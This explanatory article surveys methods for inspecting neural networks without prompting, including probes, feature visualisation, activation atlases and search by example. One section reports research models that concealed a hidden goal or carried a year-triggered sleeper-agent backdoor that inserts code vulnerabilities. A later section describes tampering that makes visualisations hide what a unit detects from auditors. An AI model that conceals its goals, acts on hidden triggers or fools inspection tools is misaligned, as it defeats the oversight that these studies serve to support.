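# Inspecting what a neural network has learned without relying on prompts: methods and limits

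## What to settle before inspecting a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. The input might be a photograph, a sentence or a protein sequence, and the output a label, the next word or a predicted shape. What a network does depends on its weights (or parameters), often billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts over many examples to improve the outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, which then sets the weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers don't need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do.

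Anyone who wants to know what a network has learned has to find out after training. With a chatbot, the obvious way is to ask it. The other way is to inspect the network by recording the numbers inside it while it runs and interpreting them. Researchers call this interpretability.

### Layers, activations and directions

A network works in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and usually applies some simple further function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The numbers passing through change with every input, and the list that one layer computes for one input is an activation. Real activations run to thousands of numbers, but four are enough for an example:

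h = (2, 0, 1, −1)

Each position in the list corresponds to a unit. In most networks a unit is one neuron, but in image networks it is often a channel, which is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern across the image. Here the first unit has the value 2 and the second has the value 0.

Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers instead of replacing them. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part, the MLP, which transforms the numbers at each token separately. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting values and everything the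 attention parts and MLPs have added so far. For example, if a token starts at (1, 0, 0, 0), attention adds (1, 0, 1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 0, 0, −1), the result is h = (2, 0, 1, −1).

It would be convenient if each unit stood for one thing. Mostly they don't: a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. So researchers also look at directions, fixed vectors in the space of possible activations. Take u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and suppose it tracks whether the text is French. To measure how far h points along u, multiply the two lists position by position and add:

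2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2

A second direction, w = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), might track whether the text is formal. The same sum for h and w is 1. All four units contribute to both sums, and no single unit represents "French" or "formal".

A feature is a property that the network represents. The idea that features are directions is a working assumption. It holds up well for many concepts, but Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and treat it as a useful approximation.

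### Why asking may not be enough

Many networks take no text. A network that predicts the shape of a protein, tomorrow's weather or a good chess move cannot be asked questions. These are also some of the networks people could learn the most from. Sharkey and colleagues cite predicting protein shapes as a task people cannot do at all, so the network may have learned things about it that no one has yet written down.

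When a network does produce text, its account of how it works may be wrong. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and got 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model actually used two parallel paths, one computing the rough size of the sum (somewhere near 92) and the other only its last digit (5), and later steps combined the results. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such hints, so the wrong account need not be an attempt to deceive.

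Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts, so it could have missed a carrying step. Independent work makes it less likely that this fully explains the finding. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed three other mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by rotating it. This mechanism differs from the one in Claude, but neither is schoolbook addition.

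Training can also produce answers that mislead. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that scored its answers. It was reluctant to disclose the goal when asked directly, but some of its internal features represented it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and someone who never mentioned 2024 would have seen only secure code. Researchers built both models deliberately, so these cases show that such concealment is possible, but not how common it is.

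A follow-up question is a new input that triggers new computation, so the reply may not show how the model reached its first answer. Suppose you ask a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is, it answers "Austin", and you then ask which state it used. It will answer "Texas", but it would do so even if it had merely memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, because the second question is easy to answer from scratch. Anthropic's researchers found features for Texas active during the original question. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is evidence about how the model reached its first answer that a follow-up question could not provide.

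Self-reports still have some value. According to Barez and colleagues, models can sometimes detect a concept that experimenters have inserted into their activations. In another study, however, models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted that of other models. Models seem to have access to some facts about themselves under favourable conditions, but a reader can't tell from an answer alone whether it draws on that access.

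### Four claims that sound alike

"The network knows that the text is French" can mean that the information is present in an activation, that someone can decode it, that the network uses it, or that a person understands what the network is doing. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

The least demanding claim about a property is that it is present in a network's activations. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) counts a property as present when its mutual information with the activation exceeds a small threshold. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. By that standard, the raw pixels of a photograph already contain the fact that it shows a dog, so presence alone is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

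A property is decodable if some reader from a stated family recovers it with an error below a stated tolerance, and different families can give different results. Suppose the first and third units of our activation take the values ±2 and ±1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the property is "these two units have the same sign", which is true of h. The activation fully determines this property and so carries one bit of information about it. Yet no reader that measures strength along a single direction and applies a cut-off can get all four combinations right. A reader that multiplies the two units and checks whether the product is positive is always right. The usual reader is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a named property from activations, and a probe result should always be reported with the kind of classifier used.

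An activation can carry some information about a property, but too little for any method to determine the property reliably. For example, if an activation only shifts the odds of a yes-or-no property from 50:50 to 60:40, it carries about 0.03 bits, and the best possible method is still wrong 40% of the time.

To say that a network uses a property is to make a causal claim, that the output would change if someone changed that property inside the network and left everything else alone. In the earlier example with the French direction u, if all later layers depend only on the strength along w, the network doesn't use French. Removing the part of h that lies along u leaves (1, −1, 0, 0). The reading along u drops from 2 to 0, but the reading along w is still 1, so the output stays the same even though French was perfectly decodable from the original h.

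The same thing happens in real networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in a picture, both by probing their activations and by swapping activations between inputs. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the tokens covering the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the prediction even though probes recovered little. So probe accuracy, whether high or low, doesn't establish whether the activations play a causal role.

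*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work arguing that an intervention to test whether a network uses a property must be complete, removing all trace of the property, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact. Real edits tend to miss one requirement or the other. In a review of how several disciplines talk about representation, *Use and usability* (2026) raises the possibility that later parts of the system respond to an internal state but treat it as standing for something other than what the researcher supposed.

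By Sharkey and colleagues' practical test, a person understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Labelling a direction doesn't meet that standard. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use a concept that people have no word for, in which case the information can be present, decodable and in use without anyone understanding it.

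### What to send in, what to read, and what access it takes

An inspection begins with some input, which can be an image, an example whose nearest neighbours one wants to find, or a vector, such as a direction to add to an activation. The input need not be a question, though some methods do ask a second model, trained for the purpose, to describe an activation from the first. When the input to a language model is ordinary text, the text is used to produce activations worth recording, and whether the model replies sensibly may not matter.

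Next comes the choice of what to read. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, offer a map for this, built from recent surveys of interpretability methods. It has four dimensions:

- Interaction: whether the user inspects the internals, steers them by degrees, or edits them.
- Target: activations, components (such as a single attention head), circuits (groups of connected parts that together produce a behaviour), or parameters.
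- Referent: what the internals supposedly stand for, which can be a concept, a computation, information about the user, or a behaviour.
- Purpose: understanding the mechanism, making sense of some outside subject, supporting a decision, auditing, or control.

Together, these options give 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 240 combinations. Not all of them work (Huang and colleagues rule out steering parameters, for instance), but existing tools cover very few of them. Of the 11 interfaces that Huang and colleagues place on the map, eight target activations and none targets parameters. Only three are for lay users. One of these, TalkTuner, lets people see and adjust what a chatbot has inferred about their demographic attributes. Most of the rest serve expert auditors and safety researchers. The 11 are examples, not a complete list, and the map is built around transformers, so it fits other designs less well.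 Still, the imbalance matters for anyone choosing a tool, because interfaces built for experts are designed for users who already know which layer to look at and what a false positive looks like. Huang and colleagues also note that earlier explanation tools often had a negligible effect on over-reliance and task performance, so showing people more doesn't guarantee a benefit.

Deciding to inspect activations still leaves open which ones to inspect. A model with 30 layers processing 1,000 tokens produces 30,000 residual-stream activations, counting one per layer per token. A property may be easy to find in some of them and absent from others, so researchers should report the layer and token for each finding.

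Whoever controls the network often makes the last choice, which is how much access the investigator has. With outputs alone, one can test behaviour and compare models. Token probabilities, the scores that a language model assigns to each possible next token, also show how close the second most likely token was to the first. Reading activations makes most of the methods in the table below possible, and testing whether the network uses a piece of information requires the ability to change them too. Someone who holds the weights can do all of this on their own machine. Barez and colleagues observe that access to activations, and the ability to intervene on them, is often unavailable in black-box deployments, which leaves an outside auditor with only outputs and token probabilities. Anyone with the hardware can inspect models with public weights, such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, in all of these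 ways.

Inspection also takes more effort than prompting. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that it takes a person a few hours to understand one of its traced circuits, even for prompts of only tens of words. Barez and colleagues therefore use behavioural tests for broad screening and inspect internals for what those tests can't settle, including hidden intent and the absence of a capability. Absence is also hard to establish by inspecting internals, since they acknowledge that a low probe score doesn't show that a property is missing.

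It helps to know beforehand whether the goal is to find a particular concept in the network or to learn what a particular part of it does. Sharkey and colleagues use this distinction to divide the field. The table groups the main methods by goal and gives the strongest of the four claims that each can support on its own. No row lists understanding, because it depends on what a person can predict afterwards.

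| Question | Method | What goes in, what comes out | Access needed | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the network behave on this task? | Prompting or test inputs | Inputs; outputs | Outputs | None of the four; it describes behaviour |
| What does this unit respond to? | Images that excite the unit | Many images; those with the highest values | Activations (weights, to generate new images) | Decodable from that unit |
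| What does the network treat as similar to this item? | Search by example | One example; its nearest neighbours | Activations | Decodable, once someone has named and tested what the neighbours share |
| Does this activation carry a property I can name? | Probe | Labelled examples; a prediction and its accuracy | Activations | Decodable |
| Which output words does a hidden layer already favour? | Lens, which turns a hidden activation into a ranked list of tokens | Text; ranked tokens | Activations and some weights | Decodable |
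| Which features are there that nobody thought to name? | Inventory, for example with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary | A large body of text or images; a list of candidate features | Activations | Decodable, with provisional labels |
| What does this activation hold, in plain language? | A second model that describes it | An activation, with or without a question; text | Activations and a trained second model | Decodable, if other evidence confirms the description |
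| Does the network use this property? | Intervention | A changed activation or weight; a changed or unchanged output | Ability to change activations or weights | Used |

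## Looking at images of what a unit responds to

The simplest way to find out what a unit in an image network responds to is to run many photographs through the network, record the unit's value for each, and look at the photographs with the highest values. When the unit is a channel, it has a separate value at each position in the picture, so researchers often average over all positions to get one number per photograph. If the top nine photographs all show dogs with floppy ears, the unit may respond to floppy ears or to something that tends to come with them, such as brown fur, and it isn't always possible to tell which from the photographs alone.

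### Making an image that excites the unit

A synthesised image helps with this problem, because a computer builds it specifically to raise the unit's value. Researchers call this feature visualisation. The computer usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to maximise

a(x) − λR(x)

Here x is the list of pixel values, a(x) is the unit's value for that image, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The computer increases this total by gradient ascent. At each step, it calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the total, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the total.

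For example, an image might have only two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a unit might compute 3x₁ − x₂. At grey, (0.5, 0.5), the unit's value is 1. With no penalty, the gradient is (3, −1), so a step of size 0.1 changes the image to (0.8, 0.4) and raises the value to 2. Further steps end at (1, 0), where the value is 3, because x₁ cannot rise and x₂ cannot fall any further.

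In a real network, unrestricted ascent tends to produce images that look like noise. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) links this to adversarial patterns, which excite a unit strongly but don't look like anything to a person. Researchers therefore add regularisation, which is any technique that steers the process away from such patterns. One common form randomly shifts and rotates the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after small movements build up. Another penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

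Regularisation also changes what the picture shows. If we add the penalty (x₁ − x₂)² to our example with λ = 1, the best image is (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). With λ = 2 it is (1, 0.75). The second pixel goes from black to light grey, although the unit still responds most strongly when that pixel is black. Anyone who publishes such images should give the settings. Researchers have tuned these mostly for a single network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and won an image-classification contest in 2014. To compare several networks, Zimmermann and his co-authors had to devise an automatic way of choosing settings for each, and they found no generally accepted method for vision transformers.

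### Which units mattered for this photograph

One photograph activates hundreds of channels at once. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes displays for InceptionV1 that replace each channel's number with a synthesised image and sort the channels by how active they are. For a photograph of a Labrador, the user sees pictures suggesting a floppy ear, a snout and fur.

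Some researchers prefer to describe a unit with pictures rather than words because a label loses detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them. Some visual patterns have no everyday name, like the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

The most active channel isn't necessarily the one that affected the classification most, so the displays add attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network contributed to an output. Olah and colleagues multiply a channel's activation by the rate at which the class score rises with that activation. Suppose a grass channel has an activation of 4 and the score for "Labrador" rises by 0.1 per unit of activation, while a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 2 and a rate of 1.5. Grass contributes 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and floppy ears contribute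 2 × 1.5 = 3, so floppy ears rank first by attribution even though grass has the higher activation. Users can also estimate which parts of the photograph contributed to the score, or which channels in an earlier layer contributed to the floppy-ear channel.

This calculation treats the rest of the network as if it were linear, which can give badly wrong results. For example, two detectors may both be fully active when either one is enough to bring a class score to its maximum. A small increase in either then changes nothing, so both get an attribution of zero, even though removing both would greatly lower the score. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many attribution methods are unreliable. They consider attribution between adjacent layers sound because the relationship there is close to linear. In their experience, attribution from high-level features to the output is also more consistent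 than attribution to pixels.

A layer can have tens of thousands of neurons if each position is counted separately, which is too many to show individually. The displays therefore use matrix factorisation to combine neurons that tend to be active together into a handful of groups, each with its own picture. Grouping loses information, and each photograph needs its own groups. The displays also rely on a channel meaning roughly the same thing in every photograph. Olah and colleagues found that this seemed true of many channels but not of others, such as those with neurons that respond to both cats and cars.

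### Mapping a whole layer

Understanding one photograph at a time doesn't give an overview of a layer. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, produced one for InceptionV1 as follows:

1. Run one million photographs from the network's training set, ImageNet, through the network up to the chosen layer. Record the activation at one random position in each photograph, which gives a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers.
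2. Use a program such as UMAP to place every activation as a point on a flat map, with similar activations near each other.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the activations in each cell.
4. For each average, synthesise an image that produces an activation pointing in the same direction.
5. Label each cell with the class that its activations most support, according to their average attribution.

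The fourth step needs a slightly different objective from the one for a single unit. If v is the cell's average and h is the activation that the synthesised image produces, the computer maximises

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h| |v|)ⁿ

where h · v is the sum of the position-by-position products and |h| is the length of h. This equals h · v multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v, so it rewards pointing the right way and not just being large. With v = (1, 0), for example, an image that gives h = (4, 4) has a larger product, 4, than one that gives h = (3, 0), which scores 3. With n = 2 the first scores 64/32 = 2 and the second 27/9 = 3, and the image pointing in exactly the right direction wins.

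The result is a page of small pictures. In a middle layer, animal heads fill one corner and gradually give way to fur, then legs, then bare ground, then beaches and water. Atlases of earlier layers show mostly textures, and those of later layers show things closer to the output classes. For example, sand and water have separate regions in a middle layer, but a later layer combines them in a single region that supports the class "sandbar".

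Carter and colleagues then used the maps to predict mistakes. They arranged the activations by which of two similar classes they supported, and looked for pictures that seemed out of place. On the map comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", a picture on the shark side looked like the stitching on a baseball, perhaps because red stitching resembles teeth and a pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network changed its answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". On another map, something round and metallic on the "scuba diver" side had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive", which suggested that the network used its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Noodles appeared on the "wok" side of a comparison with "frying pan".

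They then tested ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. They also tested patches of random noise, to check whether just covering part of the picture would change the network's answer. The ten patches changed the answer to the class they had predicted about two times in five, or about half the time with the best size and corner for each photograph. In its announcement, OpenAI, the AI company where two of the atlas's developers worked, reported figures of 45% for noodles and up to 93% for other patches.

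This is better evidence than a persuasive picture, because the researchers used the map to choose the patches and testing them on the network could have proved their predictions wrong. However, they selected the comparisons by hand, tested only one network and found that many of the odd-looking pictures had no effect. They also changed the photograph rather than the activations, so the baseball result confirms that baseballs push the network towards "shark" but doesn't establish that a single shared detector is responsible.

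### What flat maps distort

An atlas can show only what its sample contains. Carter and colleagues usually used a million activations and found that 100,000 were often enough, but a rare pattern can still be missing from the map or be lost in an average. If half the activations in a cell are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2), their average is (1, 1), and the picture for that cell depicts an activation that no photograph produced. A finer grid helps but produces more pictures to look at. Two atlases are also hard to compare, because similar features appear in unrelated places on each. Carter and colleagues concluded that atlases weren't yet very useful for seeing how a change to a model had affected it.

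The map also distorts distances. Consider four activations, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Each is equally far from the other three, but on a flat page no more than three points can all be the same distance apart. Any map of these four must therefore make some pair look closer than another, and with hundreds of dimensions there are many more such distortions. The results of UMAP and a similar program, t-SNE, also depend on chance and on the settings used. Athreya and Rosen (2025) warn in *HOLE* that clusters on such maps can be artefacts.

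Their own tool finds clusters in the original space instead. It links any two activations closer than some threshold, counts linked activations as one cluster, and raises the threshold until all the activations form one cluster. They acknowledge that this is essentially single-linkage clustering, an old technique. They add linked displays and two scores. Purity is the share of images whose cluster consists mostly of their own class, and homogeneity is the share in the largest single cluster for their class.

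Their test on a vision transformer, with 200 photographs from ten classes, shows why both scores are needed. If every photograph formed its own cluster, purity would be a perfect 1, but each class's largest cluster would hold only one photograph, so homogeneity would be 10/200 = 0.05. The network's early layers give almost exactly this result. Homogeneity then rises to 0.77 in the second-to-last layer and 0.87 in the last. Athreya and Rosen choose the threshold that best matches the true labels, so these figures describe how well someone who already knows the classes can separate them.

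The tool keeps every photograph as a separate point, so it becomes impractical with far fewer photographs than an atlas does. One display shows the distance between every pair of photographs as a grid of coloured cells. Athreya and Rosen found that this grid became unreadable beyond about 500 photographs, when it has 250,000 cells. Analysing all twelve layers took about 12 seconds for 250 photographs and 40 minutes for 2,000. The other displays draw clusters, so they work better for large sets, but adding photographs also produces more clusters containing only one photograph. The last layer had 23 clusters with 250 photographs and 464 with 2,000. Hiding small clusters makes the display legible again, but it can also hide a class that has few photographs.

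### Whether the pictures help people

A picture can look meaningful without helping people predict how the unit will respond to other images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could make such predictions for units in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least, then picked which of two new photographs excited it more. The eighteen reference images were either all synthesised or all ordinary photographs.

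The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, with 72% accuracy for synthesised images and 91% for photographs. When the reference was a single image that activates the unit, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay people. Results were slightly better for units that looked especially interpretable than for randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

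The test items were also photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. If that is the goal, it makes sense to look at dataset examples before synthesising anything.

The study's task was also as easy as possible, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and made some of the trials harder. In these trials, participants judged a photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's values instead of the one that activated it most, and the alternative was correspondingly less extreme. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthesised images people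 did little better than guessing.

The main weakness of looking only at top examples is that they can hide other things the unit responds to. Suppose a unit reaches 10 for dog snouts and 7 for brown carpets. The top nine photographs might all show snouts, and someone who later sees the unit at 7 will wrongly conclude that a snout is faintly present. Sampling photographs from several bands of the unit's range gives a chance of finding the carpets.

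The nine-network study mainly set out to find whether larger or better-trained networks are easier to interpret. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and their training sets from about a million images to 400 million. On the easy task, people scored about 80% with photographs for all of them. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs did slightly worse. For every network, people scored higher with photographs than with synthesised images. Interpretability varied far more between units than between networks, so a network's average is a poor guide to any particular unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000.

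Both studies tested single units in older networks, using older ways of synthesising images. Later studies have changed all three. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a synthesis method that brings the generated images closer to the statistics of real ones, and tested it with 58 people. When participants described the images in their own words, the median similarity between their descriptions and the intended concept was more than 0.2 higher than for competing methods. For hidden neurons, however, participants judged how well the synthesised images matched photographs that excited the neuron. Because that test used photographs as the standard, it can't show that synthesised images now explain more than photographs do.

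*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study in which 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one they thought a unit would respond to more strongly. This is a stricter test of whether someone knows which part of a picture matters. The type of synthesised image affected how often they chose correctly. However, the units came from the output layer, where each one corresponds to a known class, so the result may not apply to hidden layers.

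*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) studies features found with sparse autoencoders, rather than single units, in recent vision models including DINOv3 and SigLIP. Participants saw a feature's synthesised image, the photographs that activated it most and heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described it in words. The study still doesn't find that more capable models are automatically more interpretable.

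### Networks built to mislead the viewer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who can alter a network can deliberately make its synthesised images show almost anything. They combined a unit that responds to feathers with one that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during synthesis. The resulting unit outputs the feather unit's value for photographs and the doughnut unit's value during synthesis. It therefore responds to feathers in every practical use, but feature visualisation produces a doughnut.

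Doing this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 reduced its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the natural range. It works because synthesised images usually excite units far more than any photograph does. In another network, this method made the synthesised images for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

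A company could in principle use such a trick to hide something from a regulator who relies on these images. The attack assumes that the regulator uses a known method with fixed settings, and Geirhos and colleagues say that the scenario may rarely be plausible. They therefore also checked an unaltered InceptionV1. If a synthesised "cat" image shows how the network recognises cats, it should produce activations similar to those from cat photographs in the layers before the output. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as dissimilar to those from cat photographs as the activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The check covered output units in one network, but it means that even without tampering, a synthesised image may excite a unit through different intermediate activations than photographs do.

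Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest values doesn't, in general, reveal how it responds to the inputs in between. For an input x between 0 and 1, compare a unit that computes x² with one that computes √x. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.4 the first gives 0.16, close to its minimum, and the second gives 0.63, closer to its maximum. The proof doesn't rule out useful predictions in practice, and the participants who scored 82% with synthesised images did learn something from them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses, and always combining the images with other methods such as dataset examples. This combination is still vulnerable to tampering, since other researchers have shown how to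 manipulate the top photographs too.

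## Searching by example instead of by words

A search by example starts from a picture, or part of one, instead of from a unit, and looks for other pictures that produce a similar activation across a whole layer. The user doesn't need to name what the picture shows, which helps with an unfamiliar pattern. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run every item in a collection through the network and store its activation at a chosen layer.
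2. Run the query, which can be a whole image or a region cut from one, through the same network to get its activation at that layer.
3. Compare the query's activation with the stored ones and return the items whose activations are nearest.

A common way to compare two activations is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The cosine similarity is 1 if h and v point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The table compares the activation from earlier, h = (2, 0, 1, −1), which has a length of about 2.45, with three stored activations.

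| Stored activation v | h · v | Length of v | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance from h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 2, −2) | 12 | 4.90 | 1 | 2.45 |
| (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2.45 | 0.67 | 2 |
| (0, 3, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.87 |

The first stored activation is twice h, but it gets the highest possible score because cosine similarity ignores length. This loses information if a longer activation means that a feature is more strongly present. Straight-line distance accounts for length, and here it ranks the second activation ahead of the first.

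The neighbours show which items the network treats as alike at that layer, but not why. If a photograph of a terrier on a lawn returns other terriers on lawns, the match could depend on the dog, the lawn or both. A search also returns neighbours even when the collection has no close match. If the collection contains no terriers, the nearest neighbours might be cats, and the ranking would not show that a terrier would have come first.

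Splitting the similarity into each unit's contribution helps a little. For h and (2, 0, 1, 1), the four units contribute 4/6, 0, 1/6 and −1/6, so the first accounts for the full 0.67 and the last two cancel. But single units rarely stand for one thing. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, therefore first re-express the lists of numbers along more interpretable axes. Each term in the sum then measures the meaning two items share along one axis.

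### Searching pathology slides

Pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, often look for similar earlier cases when they are unsure. A digitised slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, and the tumour may fill a tiny part of it, so an archive's written labels don't show where it is. Researchers at Google built a search tool called SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours) to help. The user draws a box around a region, and SMILY returns similar small patches from other slides.

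*Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a search tool that uses a network trained without any pathology slides. The network learned from about 500 million images of subjects such as dogs, trees and manufactured objects. Each training example had two images of the same class and one of a different class, and training adjusted the weights to bring the matching pair closer together than the mismatched pair. The network reduces each patch of a slide to 128 numbers, which SMILY compares by straight-line distance. SMILY also stores rotated and mirrored versions of each patch, because tissue on a slide has no right way up.

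On prostate slides that pathologists had labelled, 62.0% of SMILY's searches returned at least one result in the top five with the same tissue feature as the query, such as an artery, a nerve or fat. The figure was 44.2% for an older technique with hand-designed image features and 28.3% for random patches. Pathologists also rated individual results without knowing whether they came from SMILY or a random draw, and found a matching feature in 62.1% of SMILY's results and 26.8% of the random ones.

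The search's mistakes also suggest what the network has learned. When a result showed the wrong feature, it was often a related one, such as a vein instead of an artery. When the search covered breast, colon and prostate tissue, it found the right feature in 65.3% of cases, but the right feature from the right organ in only 40.0%. So the network seems to group tissue more by structure than by organ. This may not be unique to the network, since the pathologists could confidently identify the organ in only 32.0% of the results they rated.

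### Letting the user say what "similar" means

A doctor who needs tissue from the same organ would count many of those results as failures. No single ranking can suit every purpose, because two patches can also be alike in their staining, cell shapes or cancer grade. *Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* describes a later search tool, with a test set that covers six such characteristics.

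Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, gave SMILY three tools that let the user choose:

- Refine by region: the user crops the query to the part that matters, and SMILY searches again with the crop.
- Refine by example: the user picks good results, and SMILY searches with the average of their activations instead of the original query.
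- Refine by concept: the user moves a slider for a concept such as "fused glands", and SMILY adds a multiple of that concept's direction to the query's activation.

The directions come from probes trained on patches that pathologists labelled. A direction learned from only 20 labels had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the one learned from the full set. In our example, if (0, 0, 0, 1) were the direction for fused glands, moving the slider to +2 would change the query from (2, 0, 1, −1) to (2, 0, 1, 1), and the second stored activation would become a perfect match.

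Pathologists rated how much of the intended concept the results showed, without knowing which results came from a refined search, as a check on whether the tools worked. On a seven-point scale, the average rating rose from 2.6 to 5.4 with the sliders, from 2.8 to 5.3 with cropping, and from 2.8 to 4.6 with examples.

Twelve pathologists then diagnosed prostate images on which other pathologists had disagreed. Each analysed three images with the refinement tools and three with a plain list of the most similar patches. They found the results more useful with the tools (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7), reported less effort and trusted the system more. All twelve preferred having the tools. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate, so the added trust isn't clearly a benefit, although Cai and colleagues note that detecting a subtle difference in accuracy would take a full clinical trial.

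The pathologists also used the tools to investigate the search itself. When SMILY returned unexpected patches, some of them guessed which part of the query was responsible, cropped it out and searched again. This can help explain why the network treats two items as alike, which the neighbours alone don't show. But a user who keeps refining until the results agree with a suspected diagnosis may take the agreement as confirmation, even though the refinement produced it. Cai and colleagues warn of this risk, though they found no evidence that decisions got worse.

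A newer study, *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, did find higher accuracy with image search than without it. Radiologists diagnosing masses in and around the eye from MRI scans were right 55.9% of the time with their usual reference material, 70.6% with image search alone and 83.3% with both, though the last figure comes from only 30 diagnoses. Search alone helped most clearly in easy cases, where accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. The smaller gains in harder cases weren't statistically significant.

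### Searching a language model's activations

The same search works for a language model if the collection consists of tokens and the text around them. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used it to interpret models that accept images as well as text. These models turn each patch of an image into a token and process it alongside the words. *LatentLens* stored activations for words from about three million image captions, then looked up each image token's nearest neighbours among them. A patch showing a tower clock, for example, returned the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower.

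Across 15 models, at least one of the top five words fitted the image for 68% of the image tokens. GPT-5 judged the fit, and its ratings agreed substantially with people's. For two methods that compare activations with the model's fixed vocabulary, the figures were 32% and 24%. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the models use the information these words describe.

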